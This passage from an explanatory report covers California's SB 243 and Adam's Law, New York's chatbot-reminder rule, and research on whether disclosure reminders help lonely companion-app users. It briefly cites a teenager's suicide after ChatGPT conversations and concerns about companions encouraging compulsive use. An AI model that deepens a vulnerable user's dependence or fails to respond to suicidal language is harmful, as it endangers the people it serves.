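| Suicidal language | A protocol that includes referral to crisis services, with details published online | A protocol to detect it and refer the user to crisis services |
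| Enforcement | Injured people can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day |

Adults who use Replika in California get little from SB 243 beyond the crisis protocol. The company presents Replika as an AI, so a reasonable person would probably not mistake it for a human, and the break reminders are for minors. An earlier draft, described by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, required reminders every three hours for all users. It also required companies to take reasonable steps to stop companions from encouraging more use or giving rewards at unpredictable intervals. Those steps would have addressed the Aalto team's worry about over-reliance more directly than a notice does, but the final law omits them.

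California tightened its protections for children on 10 September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws amending SB 243. The more substantial, SB 1119, is known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. The California State Senate credits the law to years of advocacy by lawmakers, families and safety experts.

In *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) describe the California law as the only American law that requires companion operators to assess risks to children and submit to independent child safety audits. It also sets default limits on how long a child can chat. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that operators must alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.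 OpenAI supported the law.

The Aalto interviews included only adults, so they don't show whether alerting parents will protect teenagers or make them less willing to confide. But the law will also affect adults. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that operators must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors. A user who, like P4, is wary of being identified may not like either option.

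### Whether reminders help lonely users

According to BTPM, New York lawmaker Alex Bores argued that people start to treat a chatbot as human even when they know it isn't, and that reminding them interrupts their growing emotional attachment. Linnea Laestadius, who had earlier studied Replika users' posts, and Celeste Campos-Castillo of Michigan State University doubt this, and published an opinion paper on the subject in Trends in Cognitive Sciences in February 2026.

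UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* reports the argument that reminders are unlikely to reduce the risks much for people who knowingly seek out a chatbot, and could increase distress among those who are already isolated. The danger probably depends on what the conversation is about. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots could be harmful, researchers say* explains that a reminder may hurt someone who came to the chatbot because they were lonely, but do less harm in a less emotional conversation. Campos-Castillo also mentioned a young person who died by suicide and who wrote in a final message of wanting to join the chatbot in its reality. A single case is a reason for caution, but it can't show how often reminders do harm.

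In experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, people who knew that they were talking to a chatbot still felt less lonely after 15 minutes. This is some indirect evidence that telling users at the start of a conversation that they are talking to a chatbot is fairly harmless. It also suggests that such a notice won't do much to prevent attachment, because people can feel comforted by something they know is a machine.

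A reminder in the middle of a conversation may be different. Suppose a widow has been talking to her AI companion about her husband's death for nearly three hours. New York's rule requires a notice at three hours whatever the subject, so an app that waited for a better moment would break the law. Most users will rarely see this reminder, though. Someone who talks to Replika for two hours every evening would get a notice at the start each day but never the three-hour one.

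Michigan State University (2026) reports that the two researchers want studies of how reminders affect emotional dependence and which wording works best. New York's rule would allow such a study, since it requires operators to tell users they are not communicating with a human but does not prescribe the wording. A company could randomly assign users to see that statement alone or with a suggestion to contact someone they know, then ask both groups about their loneliness a few months later. Outside researchers would need the company's help, because Yuan and colleagues point out that they rarely have access to users through the apps. The reports that California will require from July 2027 will not answer these questions, because operators must report how often they referred users to crisis services and what protocols they have for suicidal thoughts, but not how lonely their users are or how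 long they spend talking to their companions.
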